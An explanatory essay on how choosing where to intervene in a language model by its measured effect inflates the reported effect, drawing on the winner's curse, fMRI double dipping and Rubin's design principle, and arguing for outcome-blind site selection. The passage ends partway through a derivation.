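# Choosing where to intervene in a neural network from its internal activations, without using the outcome

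## Interventions inside a network and the choice of where to make them

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations. Its basic experiment is the intervention, in which researchers change some of the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, and check whether the output changes. If it does, the altered part had some causal role in producing the output. A network has thousands of places to intervene, and how researchers choose one affects what the result means. The obvious way is to try many places and keep the one where the output changed most. The alternative is to choose a place using only the activations, before seeing what an intervention there does.

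### Layers, positions, heads and the residual stream

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer first splits its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One version of the Llama model splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, an example from *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a browser tool that teaches these techniques to non-experts. The transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A token's place in the sequence is called its position. The numbers the network computes at any internal point are called activations.

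The vector at a given position changes as it goes up the stack, and researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step for layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

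where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream that enters the layer, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the attention output has joined it. (The formula leaves out some rescaling steps.) Because every layer only adds, the stream at any depth equals the initial token vector plus everything that the components so far have written. This makes interventions fairly clean: a researcher can swap out one component's contribution and leave the other terms of the sum alone, at least until later layers react to the change.

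The attention term carries information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel, each with its own weights that determine how much one position takes from another. A position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so only the last token of a prompt has access to the whole text. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) term works on each position separately, and its units are called neurons. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

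A site is where an intervention happens. It can be a layer, a token position, an attention head, a neuron, a direction (a weighted combination of neurons), or several of these together, such as the residual stream after layer 15 at the last token.

### Ablation, patching and steering

Ablation is the simplest intervention. The researcher runs the model on a prompt and records the outcome, which is whatever output measure the experiment uses, for instance the probability of the right answer. She then runs the same prompt again, overwrites the activations at the site with a fixed value, lets the later layers compute as usual, and records the outcome a second time. The effect is the outcome with the intervention minus the outcome without it. (Some papers subtract the other way round, among them the survey by Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, so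 that a harmful ablation gets a positive number.)

Ablation replaces the activation at a site with a fixed value, usually zero or the site's average over a dataset. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for an activation. While the model processes "The Colosseum is in", its activations carry the information that the text is English, that it states a fact about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Ablation with either value removes all of this at the site, so the researcher can't tell from a drop in performance which piece mattered.

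Activation patching is more selective. Instead of a fixed value, it copies in the activations that the same site had on a different prompt. If the two prompts differ only in the landmark, the patch changes only what depends on the landmark. The procedure takes three runs:

1. Run the model on a first prompt, the clean one, and save its activations.
2. Run it on a second prompt, the corrupted one, and record the output.
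3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the activations at the site with the saved ones, and record the output.

A researcher can also copy activations from the corrupted run into the clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that this tests whether the site is necessary to keep the behaviour, whereas copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether the site is sufficient to restore it.

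Steering adds a vector to the activations rather than overwriting them. A common method starts with two sets of prompts, such as requests that the model refuses and similar requests that it answers. The researcher averages the activations at one layer over each set, then subtracts the average for answered requests from the average for refused ones to get a direction $v$ in activation space. On new prompts, she changes the activation $h$ to $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength, and checks whether the model refuses more often (or less often, if $\alpha$ is negative). A steering experiment therefore requires choosing a direction and a strength as well as a layer and a position.

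### A worked example

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) uses the clean prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the corrupted prompt "The Colosseum is in". Suppose both landmark names have the same number of tokens, so that the token positions in the two prompts line up. The outcome is the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". The logits below are invented.

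| Run | Paris | Rome | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.0 | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| Corrupted | 10.0 | 14.0 | −4.0 |
| Patched at site A | 13.5 | 12.0 | 1.5 |
| Patched at site B | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |

The patch at site A raises the difference from −4.0 to 1.5, an effect of 5.5 logits, and the model now prefers "Paris". To compare effects across prompts, researchers usually put them on a common scale:

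$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = \frac{1.5 - (-4.0)}{6.0 - (-4.0)} = 0.55$$

A recovery of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it brought back the whole difference between the two prompts.

The patch at site B gets a recovery of 0.40 by lowering the logit for "Rome", without changing the logit for "Paris". Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch that breaks the model indiscriminately will also raise the logit difference, because the corrupted model strongly favors the wrong answer. They advise looking at the separate logits too.

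Barez and colleagues also point out that the ratio can go above 1 or below 0, and that it becomes erratic when the denominator is small. If the clean and corrupted differences were 0.3 and 0.1, a patched difference of 0.6 would count as a recovery of 2.5. *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026), which uses the same kind of ratio to study how language models weigh observational against interventional data, excludes every case where the denominator is 0.05 or less. This is a sensible guard if researchers fix the cut-off before they see the results.

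### How many sites there are

A model with 32 layers and 32 attention heads per layer has 1,024 heads. On a ten-token prompt, a researcher who patches one head at one position has 10,240 options. The residual stream has 320 combinations of layer and position. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how models recover from corrupted inputs, fills in a complete map of layers and positions for every example.

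The 1,024 heads form 523,776 pairs and $2^{1024}$ possible sets, or about $1.8 \times 10^{308}$. Directions vary continuously, so they can't be counted. But combinations can't be ignored. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a circuit in which component C works only if both A and B supply the right input. Copying clean activations into only A or only B changes nothing, because the other is still corrupted. A search that copies clean activations into one site at a time would therefore miss both.

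Patching each of the 1,024 heads on 500 prompts takes 512,000 runs, which is feasible for a small model, while patching every pair would take about 262 million. After the single-head sweep, the researcher has 1,024 numbers and still has to decide which heads to write about, study further or steer. Zhang and Nanda used an explicit rule for this in their work on GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. They counted a head as detected if its effect was two standard deviations from the mean over all heads.

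Any such rule ranks the candidates by a number called the selection score. In their sweep, Zhang and Nanda used the effect of each intervention as the score. A researcher could instead use a score that she computes without intervening, such as the accuracy of a probe, which is a simple classifier trained to read a variable from the activations.

### Three ways for the outcome to get into the choice

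The outcome of a patching experiment depends on the correct answer, the model's actual answer, and how an intervention changes the model's answer. A selection rule can use each of these separately.

The first is the target continuation, the text that the model is expected to produce after the prompt or did produce, which in the example is "Paris". A rule that ranks heads by how strongly their output affects the logit for "Paris" uses this information, even if nobody looks at the model's answer.

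A researcher can also easily let the model's output without any intervention influence her choice. For example, a refusal direction depends on the model's behaviour if she sorts the requests by whether the model refused them, but not if she sorts them by whether people had labelled them harmful beforehand.

The third kind is the output under intervention, which a patching sweep measures. According to Barez and colleagues, choosing where to steer usually means finding the most effective layer or position. Their example is the work on refusal by Arditi and colleagues, who searched over both for the direction that performed best. Some methods estimate the effect of a patch without any patched runs. Edge attribution patching does this using the gradient of the outcome, the rate at which the outcome changes with small changes in the activation. A rule based on such estimates still chooses by effect,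 but the estimates take less compute and are less accurate than measurements from patched runs.

Outcome-blind selection avoids all three. It chooses a site by a rule that uses activations and never the target continuation, the model's output or the effect of an intervention. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) studies whether the activations of models that answer questions about videos show that they have seen enough evidence to answer. The paper describes its site as "determined by a measurement, not by a search over outcomes", and the main score is the accuracy of a probe. But the researchers also measured how well the model's own answer letter could be read at each layer, and they excluded the layers where it could be read easily. They had a good reason, since an intervention there would just edit the answer. Still, the choice depended partly on the model's ordinary output, which the rule above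 forbids, though not on the effect of an intervention.

### Choose, freeze, test

The order of work should be the same whatever information is used to choose the site. The researcher first chooses the site by a stated rule. She then fixes the site, direction, strength and outcome measure so that nothing she sees later can change them. After that, she runs the intervention on prompts that she didn't use to make any of these choices. She compares its effect with that of a matched control, which is an intervention of similar size and kind that lacks the property under test.

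*What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which proposes standards of evidence for claims about how models explain themselves, follows this order with a score based on activations. The researchers used pairs of prompts that differ in one cue. At every layer, they measured how well the cue predicted the change in activations for each pair, using a fit that excluded that pair. They settled on the best layer before using the data for the later stages. They argue that a layer chosen this way can't have been selected because an intervention worked there.

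*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) keeps the same order but selects attention heads by their effects. The researchers replaced heads one at a time on a selection set, froze the resulting set of heads, and measured the effect on prompts with different names and sentence templates. Freezing the selection and testing it on held-out prompts therefore doesn't make it outcome-blind. Researchers who choose by effect need both precautions more than those who choose without using the outcome.

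Frozen choices must also stay fixed when the result is disappointing. In *Have I Seen Enough?*, the frozen probe had to score at least 0.80 on a reworded prompt (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) before any intervention. When a model fell short, the researchers didn't lower the threshold or look for another site, and that model contributed nothing to the intervention results. In *Evidence-Type Competition*, the eight components that looked best on the development data had a joint recovery of only 0.20 on held-out cases, with a 95% interval from −0.43 to 0.67. With eight or nine cases, this settles very little, but it shows why the reported figure shouldn't be the one from the development data.

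### Two questions a test can answer

The same patched run can help answer two different questions: which site has the largest effect, and whether a site picked for another reason has an effect. Suppose the recovery of 0.55 at site A was the largest in a sweep over all 320 combinations of layer and position. The largest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high, which statisticians call the winner's curse. If a probe was instead used to choose site A before any patching, the measurement is just as noisy but doesn't have this upward bias, because the site wasn't chosen for its large recovery.

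Heimersheim and Nanda similarly distinguish exploratory patching, which sweeps over components to generate hypotheses, from confirmatory patching, which checks an existing hypothesis. Their confirmatory experiments typically patch many components at once to verify a whole circuit. Which question is better depends on the purpose. Steering a model requires a site that works, so Mueller and colleagues recommend that steering work mainly maximise performance on the final task. To test a claim about what a part of the network does, they ask whether the behaviour changes as the hypothesis predicts.

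Which component appears to have the largest effect also depends quite a bit on the method. Zhang and Nanda searched for the attention heads behind one grammatical task and got different sets of heads depending on how they corrupted the prompt. In a larger model, GPT-2 XL, they looked at which MLP layers matter for recalling facts. Adding random noise to the subject's tokens produced a clear peak around layer 16. That peak was two to five times as high as the one from swapping in another subject, which barely stood out.

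A site chosen from internal activations may not be where an intervention has the most effect. *What Would Falsify It?* acknowledges that its score favours the layer where the cue is most literally encoded, which may not be the layer where the cue matters most to the output. A null result at that layer would not rule out that the model uses the cue elsewhere. The paper treats this as a limitation to report and rules out searching the other layers after seeing the result.

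## How choosing a site by its effect inflates the effect

A trained language model has fixed weights, so a researcher who runs the same prompt with the same patch twice gets the same logits both times. Chance enters through the prompts. She wants to know what the patch does on all prompts of a certain kind, say every sentence that asks for a landmark's city, but she can only run a few dozen or a few hundred of them. The patch might raise the probability of the right answer by 0.20 on one prompt and lower it by 0.05 on the next, so a different sample would have given her a different average. The gap between the average on her sample and the average over all such prompts is the estimation noise. (Some experiments also let the model write whole responses with randomly sampled words, which adds a second source of noise.)

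The standard error is the typical size of this gap. If the effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average over $n$ prompts has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so using four times as many prompts halves the standard error.

### Why the winner's effect comes out too high

Suppose site $j$ has a true effect $\theta_j$, its average effect over all prompts of the kind being studied. The researcher measures $X_j = \theta_j + \varepsilon_j$, where the noise $\varepsilon_j$ averages zero over repeated samples of prompts. Each estimate is therefore unbiased on its own, but picking $J$, the site with the largest measured effect, introduces bias.

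Let $k$ be the site that is truly best. Since $J$ won, $X_J$ is at least as large as $X_k$ in every sample. Averaged over repeated samples, this gives

$$E[X_J] \;\ge\; E[X_k] = \theta_k \;\ge\; E[\theta_J]$$

When a researcher chooses the site with the largest measured effect, that measurement is, on average, at least as large as the true effect of the best site, and the chosen site may not be the best one. The average is strictly larger unless one site would have the largest measured effect, or tie for it, on every sample. This bias, called the winner's curse, arises because luck that raises a site's estimate also makes the researcher more likely to choose that site.

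### A sweep over 1,024 heads that do nothing

Suppose a model has 1,024 attention heads, and patching any one of them changes the probability of the right answer by zero on average, with a standard deviation of 0.10 across prompts. With 50 prompts, the standard error of each head's average change is $0.10/\sqrt{50} \approx 0.014$.

The largest of 1,024 independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.25. The head with the largest measured effect will therefore appear to raise the probability of the right answer by about $3.25 \times 0.014 = 0.046$, or almost five percentage points. If the researcher tests this head as though she had never looked at the others, she gets a one-sided p-value of about 0.0006. That is the probability that one particular head with no real effect would show an effect at least this large. The probability that at least one of 1,024 such heads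 would do so is about 0.45.

A threshold doesn't solve the problem if it isn't adjusted for the number of heads. Zhang and Nanda's cut-off of two standard deviations would flag about 47 of these 1,024 heads.

Using more prompts shrinks the winner's effect but doesn't make it look less statistically significant. With 5,000 prompts instead of 50, the standard error falls to 0.0014 and the winner's effect to 0.0046, which is so small that few people would report it. But the winner is still 3.25 standard errors above zero on average, so the naive p-value stays at 0.0006.

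Cutting the number of candidates by a factor of 32 also helps, but it removes only about a third of the inflation. With 32 layers, the largest draw averages about 2.07, so the selected layer shows an effect of 0.029 with a naive p-value of about 0.02.

These calculations assume that the errors at different sites are independent, but they are usually correlated, because the researcher runs every site on the same prompts and the residual streams after consecutive layers differ only by what one layer added. If the errors at every pair of sites have the same correlation $\rho$, the inflation is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. The shared part of the noise raises or lowers all the estimates together, so it doesn't affect which site is chosen, and it averages to zero. The table gives the average estimated effect at the chosen site when no site has any true effect, again with 50 prompts.

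| Sites compared | Independent | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 layers | 0.029 | 0.021 | 0.009 |
| 1,024 heads | 0.046 | 0.032 | 0.015 |
| 10,240 head–position pairs | 0.055 | 0.039 | 0.017 |

In real sweeps, however, some pairs of sites correlate much more than others. The noise also differs in size between sites, and a head with erratic effects is more likely than a steady one to rank first by chance.

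Researchers run sweeps because they expect some heads to matter. If one head in the independent case has a true effect of 0.10, or seven standard errors, the sweep selects it practically every time and its estimate has almost no bias. If its true effect is 0.03, only about one sweep in seven selects it. In those sweeps its measured effect averages about 0.051, roughly 70% too high. The winner's curse is therefore worst when effects are modest compared with the noise, or when several sites are nearly tied.

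### Double dipping in neuroscience

Brain researchers argued about this problem at length in 2009. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures blood oxygen as a stand-in for neural activity in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. A scan typically covers on the order of 100,000 voxels, and a researcher who wants to report on a region must first pick its voxels.

Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, started from results that looked too good. One study of 13 people had found a correlation of 0.88 between activity in one brain region and the distress that people reported after social rejection. Another had found 0.96 for proneness to anxiety. Both brain scans and questionnaires give somewhat different readings when researchers repeat them, and this puts a ceiling on the correlation that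 one can expect to observe:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_A \times \text{reliability}_B}$$

If the questionnaires have a reliability of 0.8 and the scans 0.7, which Vul and colleagues thought fairly generous, even a perfect underlying relationship would produce an observed correlation of only about 0.74.

Vul and colleagues then asked the researchers behind 55 articles how they had obtained their correlations, and got details for 53. In 28 of these, the researchers had computed a separate correlation for every voxel, kept the voxels where it passed a threshold, and reported the correlation in those voxels from the same data. To show the effect of this procedure, Vul and colleagues simulated 1,000 experiments, each with 10 subjects and 10,000 voxels of pure noise. The voxels that passed the threshold correlated very highly with an equally random "behavioural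 measure" and produced convincing scatterplots. They also searched 3,315 stocks over ten trading days and found a set whose daily changes correlated at −0.87 with the temperature on an Alaskan island.

The same selection can make a region look specialised. In one study that Vul and colleagues discuss, activity in the insula correlated with jealousy at 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women. The researchers had picked the location for its correlation in men, so only the figure for men was biased upward. A second region, picked for its correlation in women, showed the reverse. Vul and colleagues point out that random data could have produced this pattern. An interpretability researcher would have the same problem if she picked a head for its effect on one task and then reported that it had much less effect on another.

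In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) named the general problem "double dipping", which means using the same data to select something and then to analyse the selection. They reviewed all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. In 57 of them (42%), they found at least one analysis whose result wasn't independent of the selection, and another 20 gave too little information to tell. The researchers didn't conclude that the main claims of these papers were wrong, since the affected analysis was sometimes a side issue and the distortion may often have been small.

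In the first demonstration in "Circular analysis in systems neuroscience: the dangers of double dipping", researchers tried to decode from brain activity which kind of object a person was viewing and which judgment the person was making about it. They chose the voxels using all the data, then split the data into a training half and a test half. Accuracy was above 90% for both questions, where guessing would give 50%. They got equivalent results when they replaced the brain data with random numbers, because the test half had helped to choose the voxels. When they chose the voxels without the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real data, accuracy fell to chance for the judgment but stayed at about 75% for object category.

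Their second demonstration is closer to a patching study that has found a real site. They simulated a brain region that responds equally to conditions A and B and not at all to C and D. They searched for voxels that responded more strongly to A than to D, corrected properly for the number of voxels, and found the right place. Then they used the same data to test whether the region responds more to A than to B. Although the true responses were equal, the test was significant at the 5% level in 20 of 100 simulations, four times as often as it should have been. This happened because the search had included voxels around the edge of the region where noise raised the response to A. So a search can identify a site correctly and still bias a later measurement made there on the same data, even if the search used a different measurement.

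### What the critics disputed

The article by Vul and colleagues drew several replies in the same journal. *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009) defended the standard whole-brain analysis as a valid single step, in which researchers test every voxel against a strict threshold to find where a reliable correlation exists. It argued that the correlation they then report for that region only describes what they found. It also calculated from the survey's figures that the inflation averaged about 0.12, which it considered modest. Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"*, called the argument overstated and objected to the demand that researchers retract or restate results. A statistician's comment, *Discussion of "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"* (2009), described the problem as a form of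 selection bias that was not new or unique to fMRI.

Part of this disagreement is about which claim is at stake. A properly corrected search can support the claim that a region is related to a trait. Vul and colleagues granted this in principle, though they doubted that every study had corrected properly. They argued that readers also take a printed correlation, such as 0.88, as a measure of the relationship's strength, which such a search can't establish. I think they were right, and the same is true of patching.

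A reader will take a recovery of 0.55 for a head as the size of that head's contribution, even if the researcher found the head by searching for a high recovery.

The inflation is worse in smaller samples. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, simulated pairs of unrelated variables and looked at the correlations that were significant by chance. These ranged from about 0.5 to 0.75 with 15 observations and from about 0.2 to 0.25 with 100, so a chance finding in a small study will look large.

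Hanson (2022), in *The Failure of Blobology*, a polemic against much of brain imaging, complains that "double dipping" is just a new label for testing a model on its training data, a mistake long known in machine learning. Interpretability researchers know well not to do this with classifiers, but it is easy to forget that the same rule applies to choosing a layer, because that doesn't look like training. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes researchers who alternate between "preliminary" plots and "preliminary" tests for months, until they no longer know which came first. Anyone who tries a few layers in a notebook before the real experiment is in a similar position.

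### Choosing the layer that shows the most of a behaviour

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) are unusually open about a choice of this kind in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They steered models towards topics unrelated to the question. In one example, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability while steering its activations towards the topic of body positions. The model started to write about standing and sitting, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to probability while the steering was still on. The researchers counted how often a model restarted like this and improved its answer. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 3.8% of 4,877 responses, and the four smaller models did so in less than 1%.

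They steered with sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to break activations down into many features that are easier to interpret. They aimed to steer at about 60% of each model's depth. The autoencoders available for Gemma-2-27B didn't match that depth, so they ran every experiment at layers 22 and 34 and kept layer 22, where the behaviour was more frequent. For Llama-3.3-70B the autoencoder came from layer 50, but they steered at layer 33 because the results there were better and easier to interpret. They acknowledge that this choice "could introduce bias".

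The winner's curse in the strict sense can't have inflated these rates much, because the samples are so large. The standard error of the 3.8% is about 0.27 percentage points. Even if McKenzie and colleagues had tried all 80 layers on these same responses and every layer had the same true rate, picking the best one would have added only about 0.7 points. For Gemma-2-27B, with two layers and a rate below 1%, the inflation is less than 0.1 points.

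A different problem remains, which Kriegeskorte and colleagues call selective reporting of accurate results. The 3.8% may be a good estimate for layer 33, but layer 33 is a favourable layer, and the rate at a typical layer could be much lower. McKenzie and colleagues say that the selection gives each model its most favourable conditions, but they describe a comparison of layers for only two of the five models. Part of the gap between Llama-3.3-70B and the three models without such a comparison could therefore come from the choice of layer. Gemma-2-27B was tested at the better of two layers, and its rate still stayed below 1%.

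The choice of layer couldn't have created the behaviour, because the models never restarted in 7,892 trials without steering. The choice also has little bearing on the study's main causal test, in which the researchers switched off 26 features at once and the rate fell from 3.8% to 2.8%. Both figures come from layer 33, which the researchers had chosen before these experiments. They had picked the features by comparing activations on matching and mismatched pairs of prompts and responses, without looking at the effect of switching them off.

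The result could still be biased if the trials behind the 3.8% had also helped to pick the layer, because the rate would then tend to fall in any second run, whether or not the 26 features were switched off. But switching off random features with similar activity, on the same prompts and random seeds, gave a slightly higher rate of 4.2%. On 20 new prompts, the rate was 5.0% with no features switched off, and switching off the 26 features reduced it by 30–45%. Neither result looks like a return to normal from a baseline that was high by chance.

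### Choosing the position where a patch does the most

Chain-of-thought is the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) tested whether the activations at single tokens of this reasoning contain enough information to solve a maths problem. They let a model reason through a question and saved the activations. Then they gave it the same question with an instruction to answer at once, and copied the activation from one reasoning token into this second run, at the same layer. Without the copied activation, Llama 3.1 8B got 8.7% of the questions right when it had to answer at once, and 84.6% when it could reason.

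They had to decide which position in the second run should receive the patch. On a random sample of 64 questions, they patched every reasoning token into every position at all layers and measured

$$\text{patch effect} = \frac{p - \tilde{p}}{\tilde{p}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the model's original answer before the patch and $\tilde{p}$ is its probability afterwards. A fall from 0.90 to 0.05 gives a patch effect of 17. The final position had the largest effect consistently across the questions, so they used it in all their experiments.

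The same position scored highest on question after question, so another sample of 64 would almost certainly have led to the same choice, and noise can have inflated its effect only slightly. But the choice still favours large effects in general. Mehrafarin and colleagues later report a high patch effect for every type of token, which they attribute to the position. The position probably raises their success rates as well, because the score is higher for patches that move the model off its original answer, and for Llama that answer was wrong on more than 90% of the questions.

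The comparisons between reasoning tokens are more reliable, because all of these patches went into the same position and nothing about how the researchers chose it favours verbs over numbers or early tokens over late ones. In Llama, patches from verbs led to the right answer 41.8% of the time, and patches from the numbers in a calculation 13.2%. Patches from the first quarter of the reasoning led to the right answer 33.6% of the time, and patches from the last quarter 22.0%.

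The study's headline figure relies on a much larger selection by outcome. Mehrafarin and colleagues report that patching can recover the right answer for 99.5% of the questions in Llama. They count a question as recovered if patching works at any combination of reasoning token and layer they tried. With 100 reasoning tokens and 16 layers, that is 1,600 attempts per question. If each attempt independently had a 0.3% chance of producing the right answer by accident, at least one would succeed on about 99% of questions.

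As a control, they took the roughly 65,000 patches that had worked on 100 questions and replaced each with a random vector of the same length, and 20.7% still gave the right answer. This is good evidence that most successful patches depend on what the activation contains, but it is much weaker support for the 99.5%. There were about 650 successful patches per question, so about 135 per question would still have worked with random vectors. These may be concentrated in the easier questions, but a search that used only random vectors might still have recovered a large share of the questions. Testing this would require running the whole search again with random vectors and counting a question as recovered by the same rule.

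Another of their analyses also selects and scores on the same questions, but the inflation matters less there. They searched for the single combination of relative token position and layer that recovers the most questions. When the model had enough room to write, the best combination in the first quarter of the reasoning recovered 71% or 80% of questions, depending on the length allowed, and the best in any later quarter recovered at most 24%. If they used all 1,319 test questions, the standard error of the 71% is about 1.2 percentage points. Even searching over 1,000 independent and equally good combinations would then inflate the best score by only about four points, far too little to explain the gap between the first quarter and the later ones.

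## Why a choice blind to the outcome can remove the inflation

A sweep inflates the winning site's estimated effect because luck in the patching results helps a site win. A researcher can avoid this by ranking the sites on something that this luck doesn't affect. Suppose she ranks 1,024 attention heads by how much more strongly each responds to landmark names than to other words, then patches only the top head. With 50 prompts, her estimate may still be off by a percentage point or two, but it is as likely to be too low as too high because luck in the patching results didn't affect her choice of head.

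The argument has three premises:

1. The selection rule is outcome-blind: it uses activations only.
2. The selection score is independent of the estimation noise in the effect.
3. The researcher fixes the rule before she sees any effect.

If they hold, the measured effect at the chosen site equals that site's true effect on average over repeated samples of prompts. To see why, write the measured effect as before, $X_j = \theta_j + \varepsilon_j$, but let $J$ now be the site with the highest score rather than the largest effect. The average error of the reported effect is

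$$E[X_J - \theta_J] = \sum_j P(J=j)\; E[\varepsilon_j \mid J=j]$$

In a sweep, this sum is positive, which is the winner's curse. If the scores are independent of the noise, the choice of site $j$ carries no information about $\varepsilon_j$, so every term is zero. The noise at each site has to be independent of the scores at all the sites, because a site's rank also depends on the other sites' scores. Independence also leaves the spread of the noise unchanged, so the usual standard error and p-value are correct. Because she tested only one head, she doesn't have to correct for the other 1,023.

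The conclusion follows from independence and the order of work. Restricting the rule to activations is one way to get independence, but it sometimes fails.

### The score should still predict the true effect

Choosing a head at random would also give an unbiased estimate, but usually of an effect close to zero. A useful score has to correlate with the true effects $\theta_j$, and the estimate is biased only if the score also correlates with the noise $\varepsilon_j$.

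Suppose the true effects average zero across the 1,024 heads with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the score has a correlation of 0.5 with them. If both are normally distributed, the highest score lies about 3.25 standard deviations above the average, so the chosen head has an average true effect of $0.5 \times 0.02 \times 3.25 \approx 0.033$. The head with the largest true effect would have about 0.065. The chosen head's effect is therefore about half the largest available, but the researcher can report her estimate of it without correction.

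### Fixing the rule before seeing any effect

A researcher may have several scores that use only activations, such as the accuracy of a probe, the size of a head's output, or the share of attention the head gives to the landmark. If she uses five of them to pick one head each, patches those heads and reports the one with the largest effect, she has chosen by outcome even though none of the scores used it. If none of the five heads has a real effect and their errors are independent, the largest measured effect averages 1.16 standard errors.

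Statisticians have a similar principle for observational studies, in which researchers compare treated and untreated people without having assigned the treatment. In *For Objective Causal Inference, Design Trumps Analysis*, Rubin (2008) defines "design" as everything researchers do with the data before they see any outcomes, including planning the main analysis. He wants them to remove the final outcomes from the dataset until the design is complete. Randomised experiments meet this condition automatically, because researchers assign treatments before any outcomes exist.

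His simplest example compares the death rates of men who smoke cigarettes with those of men who smoke cigars or pipes. The cigarette smokers are generally younger. Without seeing the deaths, the researcher divides the men into nine age groups and checks that the two kinds of smokers have similar ages within each group. She looks at the deaths only after this check. Averaged over the nine groups, the death rate is about 50% higher for cigarette smokers, but the undivided data lead to nearly the opposite conclusion. Since the grouping can change the answer this much, a researcher who saw the death rates while choosing the groups could keep trying groupings until she got the result she wanted.

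Hiding the outcome isn't enough to make Rubin's comparisons unbiased. He also needs treatment to be unconfounded, which he writes as

$$\Pr(W \mid X, Y(0), Y(1)) = \Pr(W \mid X)$$

Here $W$ records who got the treatment, $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are the outcomes each person would have with and without it, and $X$ is the set of covariates, which are variables the treatment doesn't affect. The condition holds if, among people with the same covariates, those who got the treatment don't differ systematically from those who didn't in the outcomes they would have had. A patching experiment meets this condition easily, because the researcher can run every prompt both with and without the patch. The rule about when to look at the outcomes carries over to patching.

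The definition of a covariate also helps to separate variables measured before an intervention from those measured after it, but this doesn't keep the outcome out. Activations from the ordinary run are covariates because they are the same whether or not the researcher patches afterwards, while activations downstream of a patch are not. But the model's ordinary output, which corresponds to $Y(0)$, is also the same either way. A doctor can't observe how a treated patient would have done without treatment, but a researcher can always run the network without the patch, and the activations in the last layer practically determine the output she will see.

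Rubin allows one exception to hiding everything that happens after treatment. In a Swedish study of whether cancer patients do better in large or small hospitals, 33 of the 75 patients diagnosed at small hospitals had moved to large ones for treatment. The researchers used these transfers, but not the survival data, when they designed the comparison. They also had to assume that there were no patients who would have switched hospital type whether they were diagnosed at a large hospital or a small one. Using such intermediate outcomes can be legitimate, but it requires an argument that a fully blind design doesn't need.

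### How much bias a partial leak causes

Independence can fail by degrees, and the size of the bias is easy to work out in a simple case. Scale the scores so that they have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across sites, and let $s$ be the standard error of the effect at every site. Suppose the score and the noise at each site are jointly normal with correlation $r$, independently across sites. The noise then splits into a part that follows the score and a remainder $\eta_j$ that is independent of it:

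$$\varepsilon_j = r\,s\,S_j + s\sqrt{1-r^2}\;\eta_j$$

When the researcher picks the site with the highest score, the remainder averages zero and the first part doesn't:

$$E[\varepsilon_J] = r \times s \times E\big[\max_j S_j\big]$$

The bias is the correlation times the standard error times the expected maximum of the scores. The table gives it in standard errors.

| Sites compared | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 1 |
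|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 2.07 |
| 1,024 | 0.32 | 0.97 | 3.25 |
| 10,240 | 0.39 | 1.16 | 3.86 |

The last column shows the full winner's curse, because a score that correlates perfectly with the noise ranks the sites by luck alone. With $r = 0.3$ and 1,024 sites, the bias is about one standard error. If the chosen head has no effect, a one-sided test at the 5% level will then give a false positive about 24% of the time. A negative correlation of the same size makes the estimate too low by the same amount.

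To keep the bias below a tenth of a standard error with 1,024 sites, $r$ must be below about 0.03. A researcher could hardly verify this by measurement, because even if she could observe the noise at every head, a correlation calculated from 1,024 pairs has a standard error of about 0.03. So she has to design the experiment so that the noise can't affect the score.

### How the noise gets into a score based on activations

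The inflation probably enters most often through the prompts. A head might respond more to French landmarks than to others and also matter more for the answer when the landmark is French. If the sample happens to contain unusually many French landmarks, both the head's score and its measured effect will be too high, even though the researcher calculated the score without looking at any outputs.

The size of this leak depends on two things. One is the correlation $\rho$ between a site's score and its effect from prompt to prompt. The other is how much of the variation in scores between sites comes from the sample of prompts, since real differences between sites are unaffected by the sample. If the score at each site is an average over the same prompts as the effect, then

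$$r = \rho\,\sqrt{\frac{\text{score variance from sampling}}{\text{total score variance across sites}}}$$

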